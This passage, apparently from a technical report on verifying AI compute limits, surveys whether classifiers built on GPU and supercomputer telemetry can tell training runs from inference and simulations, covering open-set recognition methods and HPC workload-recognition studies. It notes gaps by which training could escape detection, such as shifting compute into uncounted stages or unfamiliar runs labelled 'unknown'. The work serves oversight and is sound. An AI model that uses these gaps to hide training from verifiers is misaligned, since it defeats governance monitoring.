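Lawyers and researchers also disagree about whether a limit should count only pre-training, or also post-training and even the computation used to run the model (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). A limit on pre-training alone would avoid most of the trouble with reinforcement learning, but developers could then move more of their computation into the stages that don't count.

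**Producing synthetic data** for another model separates the inference from the training altogether. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate data on Frontier, an AMD supercomputer, and trained the models on an NVIDIA cluster in Texas. GPU-hours on the two machines are not directly comparable, but generating the data took a large amount of computing, and a monitor on Frontier would have recorded only inference. The Commission counts the forward passes that produce synthetic data, including discarded data. It does not count these passes if the data are publicly accessible, so whether a job counts can depend on what the developer does with the results months later. Under Scher and colleagues' definition, generating the data is not a training run, because it changes no weights.

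**A scientific surrogate model** raises the opposite problem. It is a neural network that learns to imitate a slower simulation, such as a weather model. Training one takes the same steps as training a language model, so a detector that labels the work "training" is correct. The Commission says that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to model weather or physical systems, for example, is not a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues' ban starts at the same 10^24 FLOP, though their treaty body could exempt activities that it considers safe. Telemetry is unlikely to show whether a network is learning about weather or language, so an exemption would have to rest on a declaration that inspectors can check against the code and data.

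**Forward-only evaluation** means running a model on test questions to measure how good it is. It changes no weights, and the Commission excludes it from training compute. But it can keep a GPU as busy as training does, especially when the model reads long texts in large batches. Many training runs pause periodically to evaluate the model, so a telemetry window from the middle of a training job may contain only evaluation.

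### When inference resembles training

One way to compare programs physically is by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves between the chip and its memory. A program with low intensity spends most of its time waiting for data. The roofline model, a standard tool in computer engineering, expresses this as an upper limit on speed:

speed ≤ the smaller of H and I × B,

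where H is the chip's rated speed, I is the arithmetic intensity and B is the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver. For a standard H100, H is about 989 trillion operations per second and B is about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. A program needs roughly 300 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

Suppose one layer of a network has n × n weights, stored in two bytes each, and processes b tokens at once. It performs 2bn² operations and reads 2n² bytes of weights, so its arithmetic intensity is b operations per byte, ignoring the smaller traffic for inputs and outputs. Training has high intensity because it processes thousands of tokens together. A chatbot reading a long prompt (prefill) also has high intensity for the same reason, even though it updates no weights. Its intensity falls when it writes the answer one token at a time (decode).

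Rahman and Tajdari measured how often this causes an overlap. They first found the range of arithmetic intensity for ordinary training with 32-bit numbers on an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with more memory. They then ran 286 configurations that use a network without training it, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell inside the training range. Image classifiers entered the range as the number of images per batch increased, and vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, entered it with a single image. Prefill with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, while decode differed because it remained limited by memory.

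The 35.3% depends on which configurations the researchers chose, so it is not a false-positive rate for a real data centre. Of the 286 configurations, 115 were prefill and only 30 were decode, so a site that mostly generates long answers could have much less overlap. The language models in the sweep were versions of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Developers now usually train large models with 16-bit or smaller numbers, which would shift the range. All 286 configurations ran neural networks, so the sweep provides no evidence about weather simulations or film rendering.

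Even so, it shows that a fixed range of arithmetic intensity can't define training, because widening the range would misclassify more inference as training and narrowing it would miss some training. Rahman and Tajdari concluded that a monitor must also use changes over time, and their classifier includes features such as how regularly power draw repeats.

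## Open-set recognition and the answer "unknown"

The MIT classifier labels a fluid-dynamics simulation with the name of a neural network because it has no other kind of label. Open-set recognition adds the label "unknown". Much of the research comes from computer vision, where a program that recognises ten kinds of object will eventually be given an image of something else.

A known class has labelled examples in the fitting data, like each of the 26 networks in the MIT challenge. An unknown class has none and turns up only when the classifier is in use. An open-set classifier follows a rule such as

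h(x) = "unknown" if r(x) < τ, and otherwise the k for which s_k(x) is largest.

Here s_k(x) is the score for class k, as before, and r(x) measures how familiar the window x looks. Finding a good r is the hard part.

Adding an "other" class filled with simulations, renderers and cryptocurrency miners helps with those programs, but not with programs that nobody thought to include. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) calls the examples in such a class "known unknowns".

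### Two reasons to withhold an answer

The best-known rule for declining to answer is older than open-set recognition and solves a different problem. Chow's reject rule, from 1970, deals with ambiguity between known classes. Suppose that a wrong name costs 1 and a withheld answer costs d, which is somewhere between 0 and 1. If class k has probability p_k, then answering "k" costs 1 − p_k on average. The classifier should therefore answer only if

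the largest p_k ≥ 1 − d.

With d = 0.1, the most likely class needs a probability of at least 90%. The rule is optimal if the probabilities are right, but like any closed-set rule, it assumes the job belongs to a known class.

If a classifier scores a job as 50% VGG16 and 49% VGG19, Chow's rule withholds the answer, although the job is familiar and almost certainly a VGG in training. But the rule accepts the wrong label when the classifier scores a weather model as 97% Inception. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, distinguish classifiers with a reject option, which reject inputs that could belong to either of two classes, from open-set recognition, which rejects inputs that belong to none of the known classes. They conclude that rejecting uncertain inputs prevents some mistakes but is not enough to handle unknowns.

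### Open space

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of the problem. In its example, a classifier has to recognise dogs after training on examples of dogs, frogs and birds. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, separates the dogs from the other animals with a flat boundary. It then classifies everything on the dogs' side, including a raccoon, as a dog, no matter how far it is from any dog in the data.

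They call the region far from all known examples open space. The open space risk of a classifier f for one class is

R_O(f) = (volume of open space that f assigns to the class) ÷ (total volume that f assigns to the class).

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature, average power, which can range from 0 to 700 watts. All the known VGG jobs draw between 240 and 260 watts, and the classifier labels every job above 200 watts as VGG. If "near" means within 20 watts of the known jobs' range, then 220 to 280 watts is near and the rest is open space. The VGG label covers 500 watts, of which 440 are open space, so R_O is 0.88. If the classifier labeled only jobs between 220 and 280 watts as VGG, R_O would be zero.

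R_O would also be zero for a range of 245 to 255 watts, but then the classifier would reject about half the VGG jobs it was meant to recognise. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise two things together:

R_O(f) + λ × R_E(f),

where R_E is the ordinary error on the fitting data and λ sets how much that error matters.

The 0.88 is a share of space, not the share of the classifier's VGG labels that will be wrong. The open space does no harm if no unknown program draws more than 280 watts, whereas the classifier will mislabel all of the site's simulations if they draw 400 watts. Scheirer and colleagues use volume as a stand-in because nobody knows how the unknown classes are distributed, and they offer their formula as one of several possibilities. The formula also doesn't specify how to measure distance, and that choice matters when the features are watts, megabytes and percentages.

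Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so that the dogs lie in a slab between the two. This removes a lot of open space, but the slab still extends without limit in the other directions. One-class methods, which learn the outline of a single familiar group, can produce a region closed on all sides.

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

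openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes)).

"Training classes" here means the classes in the fitting data, "testing classes" those the classifier meets in use, and "target classes" those it has to name. In the MIT challenge all three numbers are 26, so openness is 1 − √(52/52) = 0. If the same classifier went to work in a data centre that runs 500 kinds of program, including those 26, openness would be

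1 − √(52/526) ≈ 0.69.

With 10,000 kinds of program, openness would be 0.93. These figures depend on what counts as a kind. Merging the 26 variants into their ten families leaves 484 kinds of program and raises openness from 0.69 to 0.80, even though the data centre runs the same jobs. The formula also does not account for how closely the unknown programs resemble the known ones, which matters more than how many unknown programs there are.

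### Why a high score does not show that a job is familiar

The classifier's own highest score, the obvious choice for r, fails for random forests because a tree can give a high score to a job unlike any it was fitted on. Each yes-or-no test in a tree cuts the feature space in two, so each leaf covers a box, and the boxes at the edge are unbounded on at least one side. Suppose that a tree tests whether average power is above 200 watts, and that all the jobs used to fit the tree that drew more than 200 watts were VGGs drawing 240 to 260. The leaf for jobs above 200 watts then gives "VGG" a score of 100%. A job that draws 650 watts on a newer chip lands in the same leaf and gets the same score.

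Adding more trees does not fix this, because once a reading has passed the last threshold in every tree, increasing it further changes no votes. If all the trees vote for the same class at that point, they will keep doing so however far the job is from the fitting data.

In many neural networks the problem is worse, because confidence increases with distance from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying an input by a growing number c moves it outwards in a straight line. Past some point it stays in one region,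 where each class score is a constant plus a multiple of c.

The network then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P_k = exp(s_k) ÷ (the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes j).

If two classes have scores of 2c and c, the first has a probability of 73% when c is 1, 99.3% when c is 5, and 99.995% when c is 10. The gap between the scores grows with c, so for almost every direction the probability of some class approaches 100%. Hein and colleagues add that a reject option can't catch these inputs, because it rejects only low-confidence inputs.

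The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, but pixels have a maximum brightness and GPU utilization stops at 100%. It also does not cover some classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples. Far from the data, all their scores shrink towards zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

For images within the normal range of pixel values, the evidence is experimental. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its average confidence was 80% on the house numbers and 95% on new photographs of the ten known classes. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the photographs from known classes also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

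They then tried to correct this by fitting networks to have low confidence on images of random noise and on the most misleading images close to that noise. This worked very well when the unknown images looked nothing like the known ones. The share of classroom photographs accepted by a network fitted on house numbers fell from 32% to 1%. But the CIFAR-10 network still accepted 71% of other small photographs of objects and animals, down from 72%. A new network in training may well be closer to the second case, if its telemetry resembles that of the networks on the list.

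### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult concluded that the decision to label an input "unknown" should depend on the whole pattern of scores. A photograph of a hammerhead shark gets a high score for "hammerhead", fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales, and very low scores for birds. An image that scores high for "hammerhead" without the rest of this pattern may show something else. Their method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax step of a trained network with one that includes an "unknown" class.

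The preparation uses only examples that the network classified correctly. For each class, OpenMax averages their score lists to get a typical pattern, the class mean, and measures how far each example is from it. It then takes the largest of these distances (the 20 largest worked best) and fits a Weibull distribution to them, a standard curve for extreme values. For a new input at distance d, this gives the probability that it is an outlier for the class:

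F(d) = 1 − exp(−(d/b)^q),

where b and q are fitted separately for each class. A third fitted number shifts the distances and is set to zero in the example below.

When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and reduces the scores of the top m. The class in place i keeps this fraction of its score:

w_i = 1 − ((m − i)/m) × F(d_i).

The points that the classes lose become the score for "unknown". Softmax then runs over all the classes including the new one, and OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has exp(−(d/b)^q) where F should be, which would penalise inputs close to the mean. The paper's text describes F, as does *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017).)

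In this example with invented numbers, a classifier has three classes, VGG, ResNet and BERT. VGG jobs typically score 6 for VGG, 3 for ResNet, which is also an image network, and 0 for BERT. For the same three classes, ResNet jobs typically score 3, 6 and 0, and BERT jobs 0, 0 and 6. Here b = 2, q = 2 and m = 3. A new job scores 6 for VGG, 0 for ResNet and 3 for BERT.

| | VGG | BERT | ResNet | Unknown |
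|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 3 | 0 | – |
| Softmax probability | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | – |
| Distance from class mean | 4.24 | 6.71 | 7.35 | – |
| Outlier probability, F | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| Fraction of score kept, w | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1 | – |
| New score | 2.04 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.96 |
| OpenMax probability | 4.9% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 89.8% |

Softmax gives a typical VGG job the same 95.0%, because the job has the same three scores in a different order. OpenMax gives that job 97% for VGG and less than 1% for "unknown", but rejects the new job.

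Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, a widely used image network that picked the right one of 1,000 classes about 57% of the time. The test used 50,000 images from those classes, 15,000 from 360 other categories, and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images, which other researchers had designed to get high scores without looking like anything recognisable. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than softmax without a threshold. Half of the unknown images were fooling images, which have no equivalent in data centres.

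They acknowledge that the method will probably accept an unknown class that is only a slight variant of a known one. They could tune its settings on a sample of unknown images, but they write that nobody can find the best threshold for unknown unknowns by experiment.

### Is a good closed-set classifier enough?

*Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that accuracy on a fixed list is a good guide to how a classifier treats unknown inputs, although the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They trained classifiers on some of the classes in standard image collections and kept the others as unknowns. With CIFAR-10, for example, six classes were known and four unknown. They repeated this for three methods and five divisions of each collection.

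For each classifier, they compared accuracy on the known classes with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one, so guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

The correlation was weaker in a larger test, in which classifiers trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes were also tested on 1,000 others. Across many network architectures, it was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

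Vaze and colleagues also put this relationship to use by training an ordinary classifier for longer, varying the images more and making similar routine changes. On TinyImageNet, an image collection split into 20 known and 180 unknown classes, the classifier's AUROC rose from 57.7% to 82.7%, above the 79.3% of the best specialised method they compared it with. Using the highest raw score as r, instead of the highest probability, raised it to 83.0%. Better ordinary classifiers could apparently match most of what several years of specialised open-set methods had gained.

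If the same holds for telemetry, a forest that identifies 93% of networks correctly should be better at rejecting strange jobs than a recurrent network that identifies 66%. That would be a good reason to prefer the forest, but a verifier still wouldn't know how many strange jobs it accepts. The correlation only reflects how the classifiers compare with each other, so it would still be 0.95 if every classifier in the study had an AUROC ten points lower.

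AUROC does not give an error rate either, since it averages over all possible thresholds and a verifier has to choose one. The next table therefore shows the share of unknown inputs that classifiers accepted once researchers had set the threshold to keep about 95% of the known ones. (The exact meaning of 95% varies a little between studies.)

| Classifier and unknown inputs | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | Unknown inputs accepted |
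|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, shown letters | 99.5% | 88% | 37% |
| House numbers, shown CIFAR-10 photographs | 96.5% | 94% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, shown classrooms | 91.1% | 87% | 67% |
| LanguageBind, shown classes missing from its list | 78.5% | 85% | 53% |
| CLIP, same test | 62.1% | 80% | 69% |
| Seizure types in brain recordings | 55–74% | 64% | 85% |

The first three rows of the table come from Hein and colleagues. The digit classifier and the CIFAR-10 classifier have almost the same AUROC, yet one accepted 37% of unknown inputs and the other 67%. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy is the closest in the table to the MIT forest's 93%.

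LanguageBind and CLIP are vision-language models, which classify a photograph by comparing it with a list of written class names. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning from so much of the internet makes such models immune to the problem. They showed each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs to six models twice, once with all 1,000 class names on the list and once with the correct name removed. The 53% and 69% in the table are calculated from the paper's precision figures. More accurate models tended to handle missing names better, as Vaze and colleagues would predict, although Miller and colleagues found no clear relationship in models that locate objects within a picture. LanguageBind, the best of the six, still gave a wrong name to about half the photographs whose correct name was missing. A threshold strict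 enough to make 95% of its answers correct would have withheld nearly nine out of ten of its correct answers.

Adding more real class names to the list made the models worse at both tasks. Adding 2,500 random words as decoys to the ImageBind model's list reduced the number of wrong names from 50,000 to about 22,900, but it also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy from 76.8% to 68.4%.

The seizure result is the only one in the table that comes from signals recorded over time, as telemetry does. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) trained classifiers on three types of seizure and then also tested them on other types. The paper attributes the poor rejection partly to the classifiers' mediocre accuracy on the known types, which again fits Vaze and colleagues' finding. Telemetry from a few well-known networks is probably easier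 to classify than brain recordings, so the 85% should not be read as a forecast for GPUs.

Error rates also depend heavily on which unknowns a researcher picks. Vaze and colleagues increased the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000. This raises openness from 0.18 to 0.59 by Scheirer and colleagues' formula, but AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points. Choosing 1,000 unknown classes that resembled the known ones lowered AUROC by five to six points. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that changing the benchmark can change which method looks best. Outlier Exposure, which adds examples of unfamiliar inputs to the fitting data, did best on the standard benchmarks but struggled on a larger one. Scores based on the strength of a network's internal response, like the raw scores Vaze and colleagues used, were more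 consistently promising.

*Accurate Open-set Recognition for Memory Workload* (Jang, Shim and colleagues, 2022) applies open-set recognition to the sequence of commands sent to a computer's memory chips. The researchers cut the sequence into slices of 100,000 commands and built a separate detector for each known program. They report detecting unknown programs with an accuracy up to 37 percentage points higher than existing methods, with similar accuracy on known programs. However, the fitting and test slices for known programs came from the same recordings, so leakage may have inflated the accuracy on those programs.

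### What "unknown" leaves undecided

Jang and colleagues put all new programs into a single unknown class. This suits memory manufacturers, who want to find any new program so they can test their chips on it, but a verifier has to divide that class in two.

Suppose a perfect open-set recogniser has a list that includes both scientific programs and neural networks. It names every job on the list correctly and labels every other job "unknown".

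| | Training | Not training |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | A VGG16 training run: "VGG16" | A familiar molecular simulation: "molecular simulation" |
| Not on the list | A new language model's training run: "unknown" | A new climate code: "unknown" |

For jobs in the top row, the verifier can look up whether the named program is a training program. In the bottom row, the new language model and the new climate code both get the answer "unknown". If the verifier treats "unknown" as training, every new program that does not train a model causes a false alarm. If it treats "unknown" as harmless, it misses every new model's training run, and rules on AI compute are mostly about those runs.

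Improving a recogniser's ability to reject unfamiliar models can make it less useful for detecting training. A closed-set classifier might label a new image network "ResNet50", which is the wrong name but correctly implies that the job is training. A perfect open-set recogniser would label the same job "unknown", which doesn't indicate whether it is training.

Making "training" the only known class does not avoid the problem. Scheirer and colleagues describe detection as open-set recognition with one class of interest, but their definition treats every unknown class as a negative, as a raccoon is for a dog detector. It does not cover a new kind of training run, which is an unknown positive. Keeping open space risk low means labeling a job "training" only if it is close to known training jobs, and a run with an unfamiliar design may be far from all of them. To catch it, the detector has to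 extend the "training" label into open space, where new climate codes may also be.

The answer "unknown" is more useful to a verifier than a wrong name, because it shows which jobs need other evidence. In Heim and colleagues' plan, a cloud provider would investigate the jobs its classifier was unsure about. With a good open-set recogniser, the provider would not have to investigate familiar simulations.

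Once investigators have identified an unknown program, they can add it to the list. Bendale and Boult named this process "open world recognition" in 2015. In it, the system finds unknown inputs, people label them, and the system gradually learns the new classes. Open-world detection is a different task, despite the similar name, because it has to decide whether a job is training before anyone has labelled it. Learning new classes works well for a climate code that runs every week, but a large language model may have only one main training run, and that run could be over by the time its telemetry is on the list.

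## Tests with unknown programs on supercomputers

Supercomputer operators often don't know what their users are running. People give their programs names like "a.out" or "submit128.sh", and *ARcode* (Li, Cook and Chen, 2023) found that about 42% of the program names taken from job scripts on one large machine were wrong. Several teams have therefore tried to recognise programs from telemetry. Because users constantly bring new programs, some of these teams let their classifiers label a program "unknown" and measured how often that label was right.

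### Taxonomist

Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) tested Taxonomist, the best-known of these classifiers, on Volta, a 52-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Volta's monitoring software recorded 721 metrics per node every second, covering memory, processor and network activity but not GPUs. The researchers dropped the first and last 40 seconds of each job and summarised each metric with 11 statistics, such as its mean and 95th percentile, giving up to 7,931 features per node.

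Taxonomist trains a separate random forest for each known program to distinguish it from all the others. The confidence for a program is the share of trees in its forest that predict it. If the highest confidence is below a threshold τ, Taxonomist outputs "unknown". Otherwise, it outputs the program with the highest confidence.

Because the forests are separate, their confidence scores don't have to add up to one, so an unfamiliar job can score low on all of them. A single forest divides its votes among the known programs, so its scores are all low only when the votes are widely split.

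The known programs were 11 benchmarks: six of the NAS programs and five small stand-ins for larger scientific codes. To set τ, the researchers removed each program in turn from the fitting data, refitted the forests and tested the removed program at each threshold. If τ is too low, the removed program gets another program's name. They then did the same with inputs, removing one input configuration of each program at a time. In this test, a τ that is too high causes known programs with new inputs to be labelled "unknown". The best average over both tests came at τ = 0.75, which requires at least three quarters of a forest's trees to agree.

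When the fitting data included every program and every input, the forests made almost no errors. Ates and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic and report four others.

**New inputs of known programs.** Taxonomist still named the programs correctly in most cases, and failed only when τ was above 0.9.

When a program was removed from the list, the forests usually labeled it "unknown", which was correct. They did worst on BT and SP, two programs that solve partial differential equations in similar ways. When one of these was missing from the list, the forests tended to label it as the other.

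The scores for removed programs look better than they should because the other ten programs stayed in the test data. Suppose all 11 programs are equally common, and a classifier identifies the ten known ones perfectly but never answers "unknown", instead labelling every job from the eleventh as the same known program. Its average recall is 10/11, or 0.91, its average precision is 9.5/11, or 0.86, and its F-score, computed as in the paper, is 0.89. The threshold was also the one that maximised the scores in these first two tests, which may inflate them a little more.

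The researchers fitted Taxonomist only on the 11 benchmarks, then tested it on runs of five cryptocurrency miners and the password cracker John the Ripper. It labelled almost all of these runs "unknown". This is a fairer test of the threshold, because the researchers had not used any of these programs to set it. It may also have been an easy test, because all the benchmarks exchange data between nodes and mining needs very little of that.

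The last test used 58,366 ordinary jobs that 28 users had run on Volta over six months. Nobody had labelled them, so the researchers counted "unknown" as correct for every job, and Taxonomist again scored almost perfectly.

Taxonomist labeled nearly all the miners and nearly all the users' legitimate work "unknown". An operator who treated that label as a sign of misuse would therefore have accused nearly every user along with the miners. Ates and colleagues suggest using the labels to raise alarms about mining, but this would require adding miners to the list of known programs, and a new miner might still not match any of them.

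### Harder versions of the same test

*An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition* (Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues, 2021) applies a much simpler method, inspired by the music-recognition service Shazam, to part of the Taxonomist data. The method averages one metric, the number of memory pages a node has mapped, over the second minute of a job, then rounds the result and looks it up in a dictionary. If no entry matches, the method labels the program unknown.

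In their example, which keeps two digits, the Fourier transform program has the entry 6,000, so any program that averages between 5,950 and 6,050 pages would match it. BT and SP share an entry until the dictionary keeps a third digit. The method has very little open space risk, because a reading far from every entry matches nothing. But a new program can match by accident, which becomes more likely as the dictionary grows. The researchers say it is unclear whether entries would stay distinct with many more programs.

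Jakobsche and colleagues also introduced a stricter "hard unknown" test, in which the test data contain only the removed program, so recognizing the ten known programs can't raise a classifier's score. For repeated runs of known programs, the dictionary's F-score was above 95%, about as good as Taxonomist's. The dictionary did less well on the hard test, and Jakobsche and colleagues write that this result shows room for improvement. Ates and colleagues never ran the hard test, so there is no comparable figure for Taxonomist.

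Benchmark runs also vary less than real jobs. Li and colleagues collected 23,665 jobs in which users ran 12 scientific programs on Cori, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory. The jobs used between one and 2,048 nodes and lasted from a minute to about 48 hours. Their method, ARcode, turns three signals (power, instructions per clock cycle and memory used) into a small image and classifies it with an image-recognition network. They compared it with a random forest that used Taxonomist's statistics on the same three signals.

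With no threshold, the forest named 93.8% of jobs correctly and ARcode 89.7%. The forest had messier jobs and far fewer signals than Taxonomist, so it isn't clear which accounts for the drop from near-perfect accuracy. Adding a threshold greatly lowered accuracy for some programs. At 0.8, the forest correctly named only 62% of jobs from BerkeleyGW, a materials-science code on its list, and ARcode 84%.

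To test unknowns, they removed one program at a time from the training data and left the test data unchanged. The forest did better at thresholds below 0.8, and ARcode did better above 0.8. As with Taxonomist, most of the test jobs still came from known programs. If one twelfth of the jobs are unknown, a forest that never answers "unknown" would still be right on about 86% of them all, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how the classifiers handled the removed program.

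### Power curves on Summit

All the data so far came from ordinary processors. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also had GPUs. In *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (2024), Karimi, Sattar and colleagues built an open-set classifier from Summit's power readings for 2021. They averaged each job's power over ten-second intervals and over all its nodes, then computed 186 features from the resulting curve. Most of these features counted how often power rose or fell by a given amount in each quarter of the job. A neural network then compressed the features to ten.

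These jobs had no labels, so the team used a clustering program to group jobs that lay close together. They started with about 200,000 jobs and kept about 60,000, in 119 clusters. They set aside clusters that had fewer than 50 jobs or mixed different patterns.

The open-set classifier is a neural network that learns to place jobs of the same class near a common centre. It labels a new job "unknown" if the distance to the nearest centre exceeds a threshold, which is similar in approach to OpenMax. The researchers treated some of the 119 classes as known and the rest as unknown.

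| Known classes | Unknown classes | Closed-set accuracy | Open-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 102 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 33 | 86 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 67 | 52 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 93 | 26 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 111 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 119 | 0 | 0.86 | – |

The two columns are almost equal, which seems to suggest that handling unknown jobs costs nothing. There are several reasons to doubt this.

It isn't clear what the last column measures. Karimi and colleagues describe it as accuracy on unknown data, but they also report that accuracy is poor when the threshold distance is very small, and a very small distance would correctly label every unknown job as unknown. The figure therefore probably mixes known and unknown jobs, and it can't be converted into a miss rate. A companion paper by Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*,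 reports over 85% accuracy on unknown jobs.

The unknowns were also easier than those a working system would have to handle. They came from the same 119 tidy clusters as the known classes, so the clustering had already found gaps between them. The team left out the roughly 140,000 jobs that fitted no tidy cluster. It also numbered the classes by how heavily their jobs computed and made the lowest-numbered classes known first. In the row with 93 known classes, the unknown jobs are exactly the clustered jobs that did little computing.

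A second experiment trained the classifier on the first months of the year and tested it on later ones. Open-set accuracy stayed between 0.82 and 0.91. Closed-set accuracy, measured on jobs from classes in the training data, was much less stable. With nine months of training data, it was 0.92 for the following month but 0.49 for the following three. With 11 months, it was 0.58 for the following month. The team plans to repeat the clustering every three or four months and have a person decide which new clusters become classes.

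The larger problem for detecting training is that these classes group jobs by the shape of their power curves, not by program or purpose. Two unrelated programs with similar curves belong to the same class, and one program can move between classes when its settings change. The researchers found that most machine-learning jobs and most aerodynamics jobs on Summit were high-power and compute-intensive. In this experiment, it would be correct to classify a new training run with a familiar curve as known and a weather model with an unusual curve as unknown.

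### Memory commands and program files

The memory-workload study by Jang and colleagues gives the clearest separate figures for unknown programs. Their method, Acorn, finds for each known program w a small set of directions V_w that reproduces that program's feature lists well. It then measures how much of a new slice x is left over:

error = ‖x − V_w V_wᵀ x‖.

A slice is classified as unknown if this error exceeds μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the error on the program's own slices. Computing μ and σ requires no unknown programs, but someone still has to choose α.

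On a company's private data, with 40 known programs and four unknown ones, Acorn caught 97% of unknown slices at a setting that kept 95% accuracy on the known ones. The best rival method, OpenMax, caught 29%. On a public data set of memory tests, with 31 known and three unknown, Acorn caught 60% at 90% accuracy. The simplest rival, which rejects any slice with a low softmax probability, came second with 17%.

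The same method missed 3% of unknown slices in one collection and 40% in the other. On the public data, raising α from 2 to 3 improved accuracy on known programs from 89.4% to 90.7% but reduced the share of unknown slices caught from 73% to 48%. Overall accuracy would reflect little of that loss if unknown programs were rare.

Later work by Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, compared the program files themselves using fuzzy hashes, short summaries that stay similar when a file changes only slightly. They collected 5,333 files from 92 programs and held out 19 programs completely. When their classifier labelled a file "unknown", it was right 92% of the time, but it caught only 75% of the unknown files and gave the other 213 or so a known name. Some of these errors arose because one program, Augustus, was accidentally listed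 as both known and unknown under different spellings. Even if all 36 of its unknown files were among the errors, the classifier would have caught only 78% of the rest.

*SIREN* (2025) also collects information about programs and their files, partly because recognition from resource use may fail on variations of a program that the classifier has not seen. This is reasonable for an operator who controls the machine, but a verifier may not have the same access. Jakobsche and Ciorba's file-comparison method also cannot tell apart programs that run through Python, which is how most people train neural networks.

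### What carries over to AI training

| Test | Known classes | Held out as unknown | How the threshold was set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ates and colleagues | 10–11 programs | One program at a time; then six unwanted programs and user jobs | On removed programs and inputs |
| Jakobsche and colleagues | 10 programs | One at a time | Rounding chosen within the fitting data |
| Li and colleagues | 11 programs | One at a time | Results given for a range |
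| Karimi and colleagues | 17–111 power shapes | 8–102 power shapes | Accuracy compared at different distances |
| Jang and colleagues | 40 and 31 programs | Four and three | Spread of errors on known programs, with five values of α |
| Jakobsche and Ciorba | 73 programs | 19 | Search within the fitting data |

Few of these tests included many unknown programs. The 58,366 user jobs on Volta came from only 28 people, and nobody counted how many different programs they ran. The number of programs matters more than the number of runs, because repeatedly detecting one miner is little evidence that a classifier will detect another. If a classifier catches six out of six programs drawn at random, it could still miss as many as 39% of all such programs, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers chose their six programs instead of drawing them at random, so even this bound may not apply. Testing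 more programs would fix the problem of small samples, but it would take more work.

The thresholds are harder to carry over. Removing one scientific benchmark at a time shows how far a new benchmark tends to lie from the old ones, but not how far a new language model lies from ResNet or BERT, or a new climate code from either. A verifier could repeat the procedure with neural networks and GPU simulations, but the new threshold would again be fitted to unknowns like the ones removed. Kimpson found a related weakness in a GPU classifier fitted for comparison. It gave 98.8% of permitted windows a score of exactly zero, which put the threshold at zero, and he warns that small changes in the permitted work could change what it flags.

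Most of the data also come from CPU programs. This is a stronger reason not to reuse the error rates than not to use the methods, since a team could refit any of these methods on GPU readings.

The missing training category matters most, because neither more programs nor better thresholds would make up for it. In the Summit study, "unknown" is the right answer for any new shape of power curve, and in the other experiments it is the right answer for any new program, whatever that program does. Ates and colleagues rightly counted an error when the forests labelled SP as BT. But both programs solve partial differential equations, so if the task had been to detect jobs that do this, the same answer would have been correct and "unknown" would have been useless. To test a training detector, researchers need held-out jobs labelled by what they do.

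## Novelty detection and the choice of what is normal

Labelling jobs by what they do takes a lot of work, and a verifier may have reliable labels for only one kind of job, such as the inference that a company has declared. Novelty detection can work with that. It estimates the region of feature space where familiar jobs lie and flags every job outside it:

n(x) = "familiar" if x lies in S, and "novel" otherwise,

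where S is the estimated region.

A novelty detector labels both a chatbot and a molecular simulation "familiar" if its fitting data included both. An open-set recogniser also has to name the known class each belongs to. Mahdavi and Carvalho write that building an open-set recogniser by fitting one novelty detector per class performs poorly. Machine-learning papers often call both novelty detection and open-set recognition "out-of-distribution detection".

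### Drawing the boundary

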